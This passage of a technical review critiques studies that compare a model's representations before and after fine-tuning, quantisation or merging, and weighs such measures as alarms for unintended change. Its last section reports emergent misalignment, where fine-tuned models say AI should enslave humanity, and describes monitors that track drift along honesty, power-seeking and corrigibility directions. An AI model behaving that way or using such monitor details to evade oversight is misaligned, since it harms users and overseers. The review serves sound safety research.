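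The activations may have changed more than a cosine of 0.960 suggests. For vectors of equal length, it means a squared distance of 8% of the squared length. Chopra also didn't centre the vectors for this comparison, so any component shared by all tokens contributes to the cosine. If such a component makes up 90% of the squared length and stays fixed, a cosine of 0.96 between the full vectors means a cosine of only 0.6 between the parts that distinguish one token from another.

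The autoencoder gives better evidence that fine-tuning preserved the coordinates. Between Pythia networks trained from different seeds, the activity of individual features was almost uncorrelated without a rotation to align the networks. In Chopra's copies, the features agreed fairly well without a rotation, although that agreement was measured by cosine similarity rather than correlation.

The lower similarity of the features is harder to interpret because, as with the Pythia seeds, small movements in any direction can push features across their thresholds. Chopra concludes that the stable activations hide a substantial change of meaning, but did not test random changes of the same size for comparison.

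Chopra also looked for the main directions of change by subtracting the original activations from the new ones, removing the average difference and applying an SVD. A single direction accounted for 68% to 89% of the remaining variance at layer 7, but only 17% to 33% at layer 22. This suggests that tokens in early layers mostly moved along the same line, by different amounts. A few unusual tokens may be partly responsible, because Chopra doesn't mention excluding the opening token, which often has a far longer vector than the rest.

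Two of the paper's other conclusions are weak. Chopra reports that safety training is unusual in disturbing early layers more than late ones, with 30 disturbed features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. But the method takes ten features for each direction it flags as an outlier, so these counts reflect only three flagged directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. By both measures in the table, the safety-trained copy changed less at layer 7 than at layer 22. Chopra also finds that code features made up 40% of those disturbed at layer 22 by training on MultiNLI, which contains no code, but that is only four features out of ten.

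*Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (Prasanth K, 2026) studied LoRA copies of Gemma-2-9B fine-tuned on 10,000 Alpaca examples. The average length of the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations grew from about 20 at layer 5 to about 330 at layer 38, probably in part because activations are longer in later layers. Using eight times as many trainable weights changed this average by less than a quarter at every layer.

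Autoencoders trained on the original model could not reconstruct these differences. Their error was larger than the difference itself in all 24 combinations of layer and adapter size. Prasanth K infers that fine-tuning uses directions that the base model's autoencoders don't cover, which would leave a gap in safety audits. The test is unfair, because the autoencoders had learned to reconstruct whole activations, not differences between them. Prasanth K also reports that directions learned from the differences had an average cosine of 0.071 with their closest match among the base model's 16,384 directions, and compares this with zero for random directions. But the best of 16,384 random matches in 3,584 dimensions would reach about 0.067.

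New autoencoders trained on the differences did much better on unseen texts, with relative errors of 0.34 to 0.65, so the change is regular enough to learn. Prasanth K doesn't mention subtracting the average difference, so a mean shift could account for some of that regularity.

### Chat models use old features in new contexts

Instruction tuning is a larger intervention that turns a base model, which only continues text, into a chat model that answers questions or declines to. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) compared six pairs of base and chat models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on the base models and applied them to the chat models without any rotation.

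The autoencoders still worked well. Switching the input from ordinary web text to chat conversations raised the share of unexplained variance by about 5%, and switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2% to 3%. The kind of text mattered more than the fine-tuning. In the Qwen models, neither switch made much difference, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to conversations in the base models' training data.

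Similarity between the base and chat activations only partly explains this result. On identical web text, the cosine between them fell below 0.9 for 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on the layer. Galichin and colleagues examined these tokens separately and found that the autoencoder's error was only 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared distance between the two models' activations, so it captured much of what was new in the chat model. This test is fairly easy to pass. For vectors of equal length, a cosine below 0.9 means a squared distance of more than 20% of the squared length, so any autoencoder whose squared error is below 20% of the squared length will pass.

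On the same tokens, the number of features active in both models, divided by the number active in either, was between 0.1 and 0.5. With 100 active features per token in each model, that means they shared roughly 18 to 67. Galichin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mostly keeps a model's features but changes when they are active, which they call feature drift. As with Chopra's results, we don't know how much overlap would remain after a random change of the same size.

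Their study of refusals is more convincing because it tests effects on behaviour. They used the autoencoder from the base version of Gemma-2-2B to list the 64 features that respond most strongly to harmful requests compared with harmless ones, making one list for the base model and one for the chat model. Only five features were on both lists. They then combined the features on each list to match the chat model's refusal direction as closely as possible. This direction is the difference between the chat model's average activations for harmful and harmless requests.

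| Measure in the chat model | Features chosen in the chat model | Features chosen in the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the refusal direction | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Safe answers to harmful requests after removing the combined direction | about 10% | about 70% |
| Refusals of harmless requests after adding it | about 50% | under 5% |

Without intervention, nearly all the chat model's answers to harmful requests were safe. Features already in the base model can therefore control refusals in the chat model, although the base model doesn't use them for that. Some of the difference between the two lists may come from the prompts. Galichin and colleagues read both models' activations at a line break just before the answer. But the chat model received its usual conversation format while the base model received a plain one, so the line break came in a different context.

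When a feature keeps its direction but responds to different inputs, the change is mainly in shape, one of the four parts. If instruction tuning had rotated the whole space by a large angle, the base model's autoencoders would have failed on the tuned model.

### Where base-model autoencoders fail

They fail for some models. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* tested two fine-tuned models, each at one layer.

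| Measure | Mistral-7B and a copy trained on mathematics | Gemma-2b and a copy trained on Python code |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between activations | 0.965 | 0.669 |
| EV on the base model | 0.68 | 0.97 |
| EV on the fine-tuned model | 0.58 | −10.27 |
| Average correlation of feature activity | 0.958 | 0.39 |

The Gemma copy was two training stages away from the base model because its makers started from the instruction-tuned version. According to the same source, earlier tests showed that autoencoders for this first-generation Gemma model don't transfer even to its instruction-tuned version, whose weights are unusually different from the base model's. Both EV comparisons also exclude tokens with extremely long vectors (fewer than 1% of tokens), on which the autoencoders do badly.

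Nobody fitted a rotation here, so the cause of the −10.27 EV is unknown. EV measures error relative to the variance around the average, so a large shift in the mean activation or a general increase in activation length can lower it without limit. The lowest unrotated value between Pythia seeds, where the coordinates had nothing in common, was −2.11. That suggests more than a rotation was involved in Gemma, though different autoencoders respond differently to unfamiliar input. Centring and rescaling the activations would have been a quick first test.

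The cosine between raw activations was a useful warning when choosing a method in these two cases, but two cases are too few to set a threshold.

### A long stretch of training

The best evidence for a rotation between related versions comes from *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, in which McCann also compared two checkpoints of one Pythia-70m training run, from step 3,000 and step 143,000 (the end of training). At layer 3, an autoencoder reached an EV of 0.907 on the checkpoint it was trained on. On the other checkpoint, its EV was −0.86 without a rotation and 0.73 with one.

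The rotation thus recovered 90% of the lost EV. But McCann centred the activations before fitting the rotation and does not report the EV after centring alone, so some of the recovery may come from removing a mean shift. McCann also does not compare the result with matched random noise, which scored very well in the toy experiment, and acknowledges that the result covers only one pair of checkpoints, one layer and one seed.

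The fitted rotation's distance from the identity matrix was 16.81, compared with 32 for a random rotation. McCann mistakenly describes this as about half the volume of the space of rotations, but the two checkpoints were much better aligned than that implies. With 512 coordinates, a distance of 16.81 means that the trace of Q is about 371. The average cosine between each coordinate axis and its rotated counterpart is therefore 0.72, or an angle of about 44 degrees. The trace of a random rotation varies by only about 1 around zero, so almost no random rotation would come this close to the identity.

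Another of McCann's checkpoint comparisons shows that this distance can be misleading. Between steps 30,000 and 58,000 of the toy transformer, the rotation fitted at the input had a distance of 10.4, close to the 11.31 of a random rotation in 64 dimensions. Yet the autoencoder's EV was at least 0.90 at every site even without a rotation. The input consists of nine meaningful tokens and a six-dimensional position code, so it can vary in at most about 15 of the 64 directions, and the fitted rotation was arbitrary in the rest. At later sites the distance was only about 3. Rotating raised the EV to between 0.98 and 0.999 across all sites.

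### Merged models

A merged model combines the weights of several copies of one model, each fine-tuned for a different task. One method is to add a fraction of each copy's weight changes to the original model's weights. Each task keeps its own final classifier, and accuracy usually falls because the merged network's representations no longer suit those classifiers.

In *MOMA*, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that much of the apparently lost information was still in the merged model's representations. Classifying inputs by their distance to a few labelled examples in those representations was clearly more accurate than using the old classifiers. They then fitted a rotation for each task to map the merged model's representations onto those of the fine-tuned copy.

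| Average accuracy | Eight image tasks | Five text tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Merged model | 69.1% | 64.3% |
| With a rotation | 76.4% | 72.3% |
| With a rotation and a learned mask on the weight changes | 88.2% | 76.3% |
| With a linear map and the mask | 89.9% | 76.5% |
| Separate fine-tuned models | 90.5% | 76.3% |

Kong and colleagues conclude that the mismatch is predominantly a rotation. Their text results support this, since a rotation alone closed two thirds of the gap. For images, a rotation closed only a third, and the mask closed most of the rest. Unlike a change of coordinates, the mask produces a different network, because it removes part of the weight changes. They also fitted the rotation without centring, so it could compensate for a mean shift by turning one mean towards the other.

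The result applies only indirectly to ordinary fine-tuning, because a merged model combines several sets of weight changes that can interfere with one another. But the result does show that a rotation can restore useful behaviour even between models with a common ancestor.

### What a free rotation removes

*RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) argues that fine-tuning rotates the singular vectors of a model's weight matrices and leaves their singular values almost unchanged. One reason it gives is that a small rotation barely affects the size of a matrix, so penalties on large weights do little to prevent it. But rotating the weights doesn't necessarily rotate the representations, because a rotated matrix changes what one component adds to the residual stream, while what other components have added can stay the same.

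A rotation fitted to activations can also look useful when nothing has really rotated. Suppose fine-tuning makes a model slightly more likely to refuse medical questions. It might do this by adding to each representation, along a refusal direction v, a small multiple ε of the representation's component along a medical direction u. If u and v are perpendicular, uncorrelated across the anchors and have variances a² and b², the average squared change is ε²a². A rotation by a small angle θ from u towards v imitates part of this, but it also moves v towards −u, which creates new errors. The average squared error after the rotation is

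(ε − θ)²a² + θ²b².

The squared difference that remains after rotation is smallest at θ = εa²/(a² + b²), where the rotation removes a share a²/(a² + b²) of the squared change. The rotation therefore removes half the evidence of the new behaviour if both directions vary equally, and 90% if the medical direction has nine times the variance of the refusal direction. It removes less of a change that affects only rare inputs, because u then varies little across the anchors.

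The best rotation removes just as much of a less specific change. If the representations vary equally in all directions and fine-tuning applies a small random linear map to them, the rotation removes about half of the squared change.

If the new version differs from the old one only by independent random noise, fitting a rotation can also make the match on test anchors worse than using no rotation. When representations are spread equally in all directions, a rotation fitted on n anchors removes about d/(2n) of the squared error on those anchors and adds about the same amount on new ones, where d is the number of coordinates. With 4,096 coordinates and 10,000 anchors, each change is about 20%.

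In light fine-tuning, an unconstrained rotation is more likely to remove real signal than to correct the coordinates. The main changes are probably a mean shift and movement along a few directions, at least in early layers. Old probes and autoencoders mostly keep working without conversion, which is strong evidence that the coordinates have not rotated much. Instruction tuning also seems to preserve the coordinates in most models, and the largest change is probably in the shape of the representations, as existing features respond to new inputs. Rotation may well dominate over most of a pretraining run, but only one measurement supports this. A developer comparing checkpoints that far apart needs the rotation to reuse old tools, but should still record its size.

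### Comparing three errors

A developer doesn't have to decide in advance which case applies, because three errors on the same anchors give most of the answer:

- With no map, the squared error is ‖X − Y‖².
- With the mean removed, it is ‖X_c − Y_c‖².
- With a rotation fitted, it is ‖X_cQ − Y_c‖².

The first drop is due to the mean shift, the second to the rotation, and the remainder to scale and shape. Dividing all three by ‖X_c‖² makes layers comparable. The split is only approximate on separate test anchors.

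If subtracting the mean shift removes most of the alignment error, adjusting a probe's threshold may be enough to keep it working. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that a probe fixed before training can fail because representations shift across its boundary, even though a newly fitted probe still separates the classes. The mean shift is also worth saving because it may reveal what the fine-tuning data were about.

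A large second drop on test anchors may mean that the coordinates have turned, or that the rotation is fitting a change like the one in the medical example. Old probes and autoencoders can help distinguish the two. If they fail on the centred activations but recover after the rotation, the coordinates have probably turned. If they work about as well without the rotation, the developer should count the drop as part of the change and look for unusual anchors using the error measured after removing only the mean.

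## Tests of the alignment error as a warning signal

Almost every update to a model produces some alignment error, so a developer needs to know how large an error should prompt an investigation. A useful threshold is exceeded when the model's function has changed (sensitivity), but not when only the coordinates have changed or the difference is noise (specificity). Testing a threshold for both requires pairs of versions whose difference in function is already known.

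### Deleting information from BERT

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, applied this idea to Procrustes, CKA and canonical correlation analysis (CCA). CCA finds pairs of directions, one in each network, along which the activations are most strongly correlated. The best variant they tested, PWCCA, gives more weight to directions that matter more in the representation. Before comparing representations, they centred each one and divided it by its overall size.

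The first test, for specificity, used five pairs of 12-layer BERT language models that differed only in their random seed. PWCCA placed layer 7 of one network further from layer 7 of the other than from any other layer in its own network, so the seed affected the distance more than depth did. CKA could distinguish layer 7 from layers three positions away, while Procrustes could do so only at four or five positions.

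The sensitivity test deleted principal components from the last layer of a BERT model, starting with the smallest. The damage counted as detectable once the distance from the original layer exceeded the distance between models trained from two different random seeds. The test also tracked how accurately a probe could classify sentiment from the remaining components. The probe's accuracy was 80% before any deletions, and guessing would give 50%.

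| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA did worst because it depends on the squares of the variances, so deleting low-variance components has little effect on it. The squared Procrustes distance after normalisation is 2 − 2√r, where r is the share of the variance held by the remaining components. Suppose one direction holds half the variance and 50 others hold 1% each. Deleting those 50 gives a squared Procrustes distance of 0.59, on a scale from 0 to 2, but lowers CKA only from 1 to 0.99.

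The distance between seeds is too lenient a threshold for a fine-tuned copy. With a lower threshold, all three measures would have detected the damage earlier.

Ding and colleagues also tested the measures without a threshold. They chose the representation with the best accuracy in each collection as a reference, and checked whether representations further from the reference also differed more from it in accuracy. The table gives some of the rank correlations, where 1 means the two orderings agree perfectly.

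| Versions compared | Measure of function | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 BERT models, all layers | Sentiment probe | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| 10 BERT models with components deleted | Sentiment probe | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| 100 fine-tuned copies of one BERT model | Misleading sentence pairs (HANS) | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
| 100 BERT models, different pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Antonym test | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
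| The same 100 models | Number test | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |
| 100 image classifiers, different seeds | Corrupted images | 0.060 | 0.041 | not computed |

The third row is the most relevant to unintended changes. All 100 copies came from the same pretrained model and did about equally well on ordinary test sentences, but their accuracy on the misleading pairs ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. The anchors were ordinary sentences, so Procrustes detected part of a hidden difference without anyone choosing anchors to reveal it. However, the reference was the copy that did best on the misleading pairs, which a developer who doesn't know about the problem can't identify.

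When the pretraining seeds differed too, the correlations almost disappeared. Differences between seeds may have hidden the signal, although Ding and colleagues point out that accuracy also varied less in these collections.

A later benchmark, *ReSi* (2024), calls this method grounding by prediction. It adds grounding by design, in which researchers build groups of models that differ in a known way and check whether a measure distinguishes them. Grounding by design is closer to what a developer needs, because the known difference can be a planted fault.

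### Early warnings and false alarms

In *The Geometric Canary*, Raju (2026) tests Procrustes as a warning signal for language models and advises against using it for most monitoring. The paper compares Procrustes with CKA and with Shesha, Raju's own measure. The original version of Shesha splits the coordinates of a single representation into two halves and checks whether both place the same inputs close together.

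To detect drift, Raju uses a different calculation that is also called Shesha. It computes the cosine distances between all pairs of inputs in each version, and the drift is 1 minus the rank correlation between the two lists of distances. Like CKA and Procrustes, this score does not change when the representations are rotated. Raju attributes Shesha's advantage to its sensitivity to rotations, but only the original form of Shesha is sensitive to them.

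The experiments covered four kinds of change:

- 23 pairs of models, nearly all a base model and its instruction-tuned version, with 0.14 to 7 billion parameters
- random noise, added at 51 levels to 26 sentence-embedding models and at fewer levels to 16 language models
- quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits
- LoRA changes of different ranks and sizes.

The next table gives the main results. The average Procrustes drift comes from *Geometric Stability* (Raju, 2026), an earlier paper on the same experiments.

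| Result | Procrustes | Shesha | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average drift in the 23 pairs | 15.0% | 25.1% | 12.9% |
| Noise level at which drift passed 5% | 0.040 | 0.123 | 0.136 |
| Rank correlation with lost accuracy under noise | 0.935 | 0.927 | 0.937 |
| False alarms when accuracy fell by less than 1% | 44% | 7.3% | 7.3% |
| AUROC for LoRA changes | 0.988 | 0.990 | 0.987 |
| Harmful LoRA changes caught with 5% false alarms | 85.4% | 90.2% | not reported |

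Raju concludes from the first row that Shesha is nearly twice as sensitive as CKA. But the measures have different scales, so a higher percentage doesn't mean a measure detects more.

The comparison of the 23 pairs has other problems. Raju added a chat template, the markers that frame a conversation, for every model that came with one. Base models often have none, so the two versions in some pairs probably processed different text. The lowest Procrustes and CKA drift was between Pythia-1B and a version trained separately on deduplicated text. Procrustes drift was lower than CKA drift in all 11 pairs with up to 1.1 billion parameters and higher in all 12 larger pairs. This sharp break probably comes from a change in how the scores were calculated.

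### One threshold for three scales

The false-alarm rates all depend on a threshold of 5%, which Raju applied to every measure. The average scores for the embedding models show why this is unfair to Procrustes. I have no need of new experiments to check it, because squaring the published scores is enough:

| Noise level | Accuracy lost (%) | Procrustes | Procrustes squared | Shesha | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
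| 0.05 | 0.0 | 0.076 | 0.006 | 0.012 | 0.009 |
| 0.10 | 0.4 | 0.154 | 0.024 | 0.054 | 0.039 |
| 0.15 | 1.4 | 0.232 | 0.054 | 0.115 | 0.090 |
| 0.20 | 2.8 | 0.315 | 0.099 | 0.208 | 0.171 |

Doubling the noise from 0.05 to 0.10 doubles the Procrustes score but more than quadruples the Shesha and CKA scores. Procrustes therefore behaves like a distance here, while the other two behave like squared distances. A small distance is much larger than its square, so the Procrustes score passes 5% at a much lower noise level.

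Squaring the Procrustes score makes it roughly comparable with the Shesha and CKA scores without changing how it ranks the versions. On these averages, Shesha then passes 5% at a noise level of about 0.10, CKA at 0.11 and Procrustes at just under 0.15, so Procrustes gives the latest warning instead of the earliest.

The same correction removes another of the study's findings. For the smallest LoRA changes, which barely affected accuracy, Raju reports a drift of 1.50% for Procrustes and 0.04% for Shesha, and calls this a 37-fold inflation. Squaring the Procrustes score gives 0.02%, which is below Shesha's 0.04%.

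Raju instead attributes the false alarms to small disturbances that add up over the many weak directions Procrustes includes. This may contribute, but the AUROC values suggest its effect is small, since they don't depend on a threshold and differ by at most 0.003. With its threshold set to give 5% false alarms, Procrustes still caught 85.4% of the harmful changes. Most of the sixfold gap in false alarms therefore comes from the shared threshold. The remaining difference is about five percentage points in sensitivity, which would be only two cases if the benchmark contained 41 harmful changes, as the percentages suggest.

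A figure caption in the same paper gives lower false-alarm rates, 38.7% for Procrustes and 6.5% for Shesha, and Raju doesn't explain the discrepancy. The rates in the text match 18 and 3 cases out of 41, and those in the caption match 48 and 8 out of the 124 observations it mentions. The two sets of rates probably cover different cases. The caption refers only to LoRA changes, whereas Raju says in the earlier paper that the false-alarm experiment also included noise and quantisation. Procrustes has about six times as many false alarms as Shesha by either count.

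The benchmark also does not closely resemble real fine-tuning. Raju describes the LoRA changes only by their rank and "initialization scale", and mentions no training data or steps. Since a standard LoRA addition starts at zero, these additions were apparently random matrices.

This study measured function by how accurately a classifier could sort film-review sentences into positive and negative. A new classifier was fitted to each version's representations, so it could adapt to changes that would disrupt the model's own later layers. None of the experiments measured refusals or any other safety-relevant behaviour.

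For a similar reason, the high correlations with lost accuracy are weak evidence. More noise increases the drift and lowers the accuracy, so almost any measure that grows with the noise would correlate strongly with lost accuracy.

### A bound on the change in loss

Lin and Sun (2026), in *PRISM*, connect the alignment error to a model's loss, which is a more direct measure of function. Let R and R′ be the average losses of the old and new versions on n tokens. X and Y contain the final-layer representations of these tokens, without centring, and H and H′ are the output matrices that turn representations into logits. For every rotation Q,

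|R − R′| ≤ K √[(ρ − ρ′)² + 2ρρ′(1 − Ω)] + √2 ‖Y(QᵀH − H′)‖ / √n.

Here ρ = ‖X‖/√n and ρ′ = ‖Y‖/√n are the typical lengths of the representations, and Ω = tr(XᵀYQᵀ) / (‖X‖‖Y‖) is 1 if the representations match up to a scale factor. K is the largest distance between the output vectors of any two tokens in H. The expression under the square root is the squared alignment error per token, split into scale and shape. The last term covers changes to the output layer.

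The proof compares each version with a hybrid that rotates the new version's representations back into the old coordinates and applies the old output matrix.

1. The difference in loss between the two versions is at most the difference between the old version and the hybrid, plus the difference between the hybrid and the new version.
2. The old version and the hybrid share an output matrix, so only their representations differ. The gradient of the loss is the sum of pⱼ(hⱼ − h_y) over all wrong tokens j, where pⱼ is the token's probability, hⱼ its output vector and h_y the correct token's output vector. These probabilities add up to at most 1, so the gradient is never longer than K. Moving a representation by a distance D therefore changes the loss by at most KD.
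3. The average of these distances is at most their root mean square, ‖X − YQᵀ‖/√n. Expanding the square gives the first term of the bound.
4. The hybrid and the new version start from the same representations but compute different logits. The loss changes by at most √2 times the distance between the two sets of logits, which gives the second term.

The bound holds for any rotation Q, and Lin and Sun apply none by default (Q = I). This suits fine-tuned copies, which mostly keep their original coordinates. With Q = I, the second term is exactly zero if LoRA leaves the output matrix unchanged. But the shape part then also includes any rotation and most of any mean shift, so it isn't the error that remains after Procrustes alignment.

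### How well the bound ranks versions

Lin and Sun tested the bound on quantised versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, using 512 examples from each of five benchmarks. The average rank correlation between the bound and the actual change in loss was 0.875. The table shows some of the Llama results on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark.

| Quantised version | Ω | Bound | Actual change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
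| GGUF, 8 bits | 0.999 | 23.0 | 0.0002 |
| GGUF, 4 bits | 0.977 | 98.1 | 0.036 |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 0.930 | 136.7 | 0.142 |
| GGUF, 3 bits | 0.941 | 143.8 | 0.081 |
| NF4, 4 bits | 0.913 | 155.4 | 0.075 |
| GGUF, 2 bits | 0.775 | 267.7 | 0.366 |

The bound is far too loose to show that a version is safe to release. A model that gave every token in Llama's vocabulary the same probability would have a loss of only 11.8, yet the bound allows the 8-bit version's loss to change by 23. Lin and Sun give two main reasons. The proof assumes the worst possible effect for every token, although small movements barely affect confident correct predictions. It also adds up the sizes of increases and decreases in loss, which partly cancel in reality.

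They therefore recommend the bound for ranking versions, but other measures do this equally well. In the same tests, the average rank correlation was 0.898 for Procrustes distance, 0.899 for both CKA and a CCA-based measure, and 0.906 for the full bound with the best rotation. None of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Like Raju's AUROC values, these results suggest that the choice of measure matters little without a common threshold.

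Splitting the error still helps to locate a fault. In the 2-bit Llama version, the shape part was about 9,000 and the scale part only 24, so the representations had moved relative to one another but had hardly grown. In a 6-bit version of Qwen, the representations on one benchmark were almost unchanged and the output layer accounted for three quarters of the bound, so comparing only the representations would have missed most of the change.

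A second set of tests used LoRA copies trained on questions about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) or social bias (BBQ). Lin and Sun saved a checkpoint every 25 steps and measured how much the model had forgotten on the five other benchmarks. The rank correlation between drift and forgetting averaged 0.831 for Llama. Both tend to grow during training, so comparing checkpoints from one run is a fairly easy test.

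The bound is harder to compare across different kinds of text. At the end of training on TruthfulQA, the bound for Llama was 148 on ARC, a set of science questions, and 50 on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. But the loss changed by only 0.03 on ARC, compared with 0.13 on GSM8K, so a single threshold on the bound would have flagged the text with the smaller change first.

Lin and Sun also tried to reduce forgetting by penalising the shape part during training. For the Llama copy trained on TruthfulQA, the penalty lowered the average change in loss from 0.843 to 0.681, which is some evidence that the change of shape contributes to forgetting. But in three other settings, which had less drift, the penalty changed the average by less than 10% in either direction.

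The practical advantage of comparing representations is that it needs few examples. With eight sequences per benchmark, the bound with the best rotation ranked the quantised Llama versions almost exactly as well as with 512 (a correlation of 0.93 in both cases). The change in loss reached a correlation of only 0.80 on the same eight sequences and needed 128 to match the bound. The bound could therefore help when a developer has few test prompts for a behaviour, though ranking heavily quantised models is much easier than detecting a subtle change after fine-tuning.

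### Similar drift, different damage

Tonmoy (2026), in *Geometric Drift Metrics are Insufficient*, argues that such measures can detect a change but can't be used to determine its effect. The main experiment used E5, a text-embedding model for search. Some copies received further contrastive training, similar to E5's original training. Others were trained to fill in masked words, a task that doesn't reward good search results. Tonmoy measured drift by CKA and by the share of each text's ten nearest neighbours that stayed the same, but did not test Procrustes. The last two columns show the change in search quality (nDCG) on two benchmarks, in percentage points.

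| Change to E5 | Neighbours kept | CKA | MS MARCO | NFCorpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random LoRA-like change | 97% | 1.00 | 0.0 | +3.4 |
| Contrastive training, LoRA | 60% | 0.88 | −2.1 | −1.4 |
| Contrastive training, all weights | 57% | 0.85 | −2.8 | −1.6 |
| Random noise in all weights | 57% | 0.88 | −1.3 | −6.6 |
| Masked words from Wikipedia, LoRA | 48% | 0.82 | −9.7 | −11.8 |
| Masked words from MS MARCO, LoRA | 43% | 0.81 | −10.2 | −12.7 |

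Tonmoy treats the last five rows as having about the same drift, but the two masked-word copies had clearly moved furthest and were also the most damaged. A threshold of 50% of neighbours kept would have flagged only those two. The two rows at 57% are better evidence that models with similar drift can differ in damage. Random noise harmed the results on NFCorpus about four times as much as contrastive training of all weights did, even though CKA was slightly higher with the noise.

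The first row also points to a problem with Raju's LoRA benchmark. In every layer, the random change to the weights was as large as the trained LoRA change in the second row, but it barely changed the representations. Random LoRA changes are therefore a poor guide to the drift that real fine-tuning causes.

A second experiment used BERT, which originally learned by filling in masked words. More of this training kept 84% of the neighbours and improved search on NFCorpus by 1.2 points. Contrastive training caused more drift, keeping only 32% of the neighbours, but improved search by 16 points. An alarm based on drift alone would therefore have flagged the more successful update.

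The alignment error can still be useful despite both results, and Tonmoy accepts that drift correlates with damage among similarly trained copies. But the error has to be compared with that of similar updates, and the model's behaviour has to be tested to learn whether the change was an improvement.

### Calibrating an alarm

These results suggest a way to use the alignment error between a model and its fine-tuned copies as a warning signal, by extending the no-change control from the word-vector studies.

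1. **Choose the anchors and divide them into groups.** The groups might include medical questions, program code, casual conversation and requests that the model should refuse. Any chat template must be the same for both versions. If the comparison uses a rotation, measure the error on held-out anchors.

2. **Train harmless copies as a baseline.** They should match the real update in training method as well as in amount of data and number of steps, with different seeds and datasets. As Cao and colleagues' results show, harmless data doesn't guarantee a harmless copy, so the developer has to test the behaviour of each one and exclude those that have changed in unwanted ways.

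3. **Set a separate threshold for each measure, layer and group of anchors.** The thresholds should come from the harmless copies and not from a round number such as 5%.

4. **Plant known faults.** As with the artificial changes of word meaning, the developer counts how many of them the alarm catches.

5. **Test the behaviour of flagged versions.** The group with the unusual error indicates which prompts to try first.

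Paul (2026) uses a similar baseline, but with the weights of LoRA adapters instead of representations. Paul trained 38 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, some healthy and others trained on reversed preferences about harmlessness or helpfulness. A classifier then used several features to detect drift, including how closely each adapter's main directions matched the average of the healthy ones. It reached an AUROC of 1.00 within a single training method, and that limit is a good reason to match the training method in step two.

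Pooling anchors into groups reduces false alarms but doesn't eliminate them. If a developer compares the new version with 19 harmless copies and flags any group in which the new version has the highest error, the chance of a false alarm is 5% for one group but about 40% for ten independent groups.

A small change brings the overall false-alarm rate back to 1 in 20. For each group, the developer divides every copy's error by the median error of all 20 copies, including the new one. Each copy's score is its highest ratio in any group, and the alarm sounds if the new version has the highest score. If the new version is another harmless copy, it is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to twentieth. This doesn't hold if its training differed from that of the other copies, for example by using ten times as much data.

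The test with planted faults also needs a reasonable number of copies. If the alarm catches all 20 faulty copies, the developer can be 95% confident only that it catches at least 86% of faults of that kind. Raising the 86% to 95% would take 59 faulty copies without a miss. The result also gives little evidence about kinds of fault that the developer did not plant.

Even a well-calibrated alarm will often be wrong if unintended changes are rare. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 updates contain one, and the alarm catches 85% of them with a false-alarm rate of 5%, about as well as Procrustes did on Raju's LoRA cases. It would correctly flag about 43 updates and wrongly flag about 48, so more than half of its warnings would be false. It would also miss about seven updates with unintended changes, which the developer could find only by testing the behaviour of some updates it did not flag.

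## Detecting harmful changes of behaviour from internal measurements

An alarm based on alignment error responds to the size of a change, regardless of its effect on behaviour. Other methods measure movement in particular directions, such as away from honesty, or are used to interpret the change. Researchers have mostly tested these methods on models deliberately fine-tuned to misbehave, because they can then grade the harm.

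### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is bad behaviour that spreads from a narrow fine-tuning task to unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues first reported it in models fine-tuned to write insecure code. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) recounts that these models also gave alarming answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as that AI should enslave humanity. The same code had little effect when the training data presented it as teaching material. Fine-tuning on subtly harmful medical advice or risky financial advice has since produced the same kind of behaviour.

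The misbehaviour may appear late in training. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tracked models that became misaligned while learning to write insecure code. On average, they had acquired 93% of that skill before the misalignment appeared. A developer could therefore use a detector that worked at every checkpoint to decide when to stop training, and lose little of the skill.

The detector has to separate the harmful change from the intended one, which is usually larger. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) shows how hard this can be. In Qwen2.5-32B, training on secure code moved the representations about as far along an "alignment axis" as training on insecure code did. Fully fine-tuned copies moved all the way along it while hardly misbehaving. So a direction named after alignment can evidently respond mainly to ordinary fine-tuning. Only insecure code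 strengthened a second direction, linked to a misaligned persona, and under full fine-tuning the sign of that change reversed, though this reversal was seen with only one random seed.

### Drift along seven traits

In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) combined directions for seven traits instead of relying on a single direction. The traits were honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. Their monitor works in three steps.

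1. For each trait, five system prompts encourage it and five discourage it. The researchers pair each prompt with 30 questions and record the activations at the last token of the input. The average under the encouraging prompts minus the average under the discouraging ones, scaled to length 1, is the trait direction d. This step uses only the original model.
2. Every ten training steps, the current version processes 115 neutral prompts. If μ₀ is the average activation of the original model and μₖ that of checkpoint k, the drift along the trait is (μₖ − μ₀)·d.
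3. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, estimates from the seven drifts what share of the model's answers would be misaligned. An estimate above 6% raises the alarm.

For comparison, each checkpoint answered 72 open-ended questions, and GPT-4o graded the answers. If all 72 answers could be graded, five misaligned ones were enough to label a checkpoint "dangerous", so labels near the threshold are noisy.

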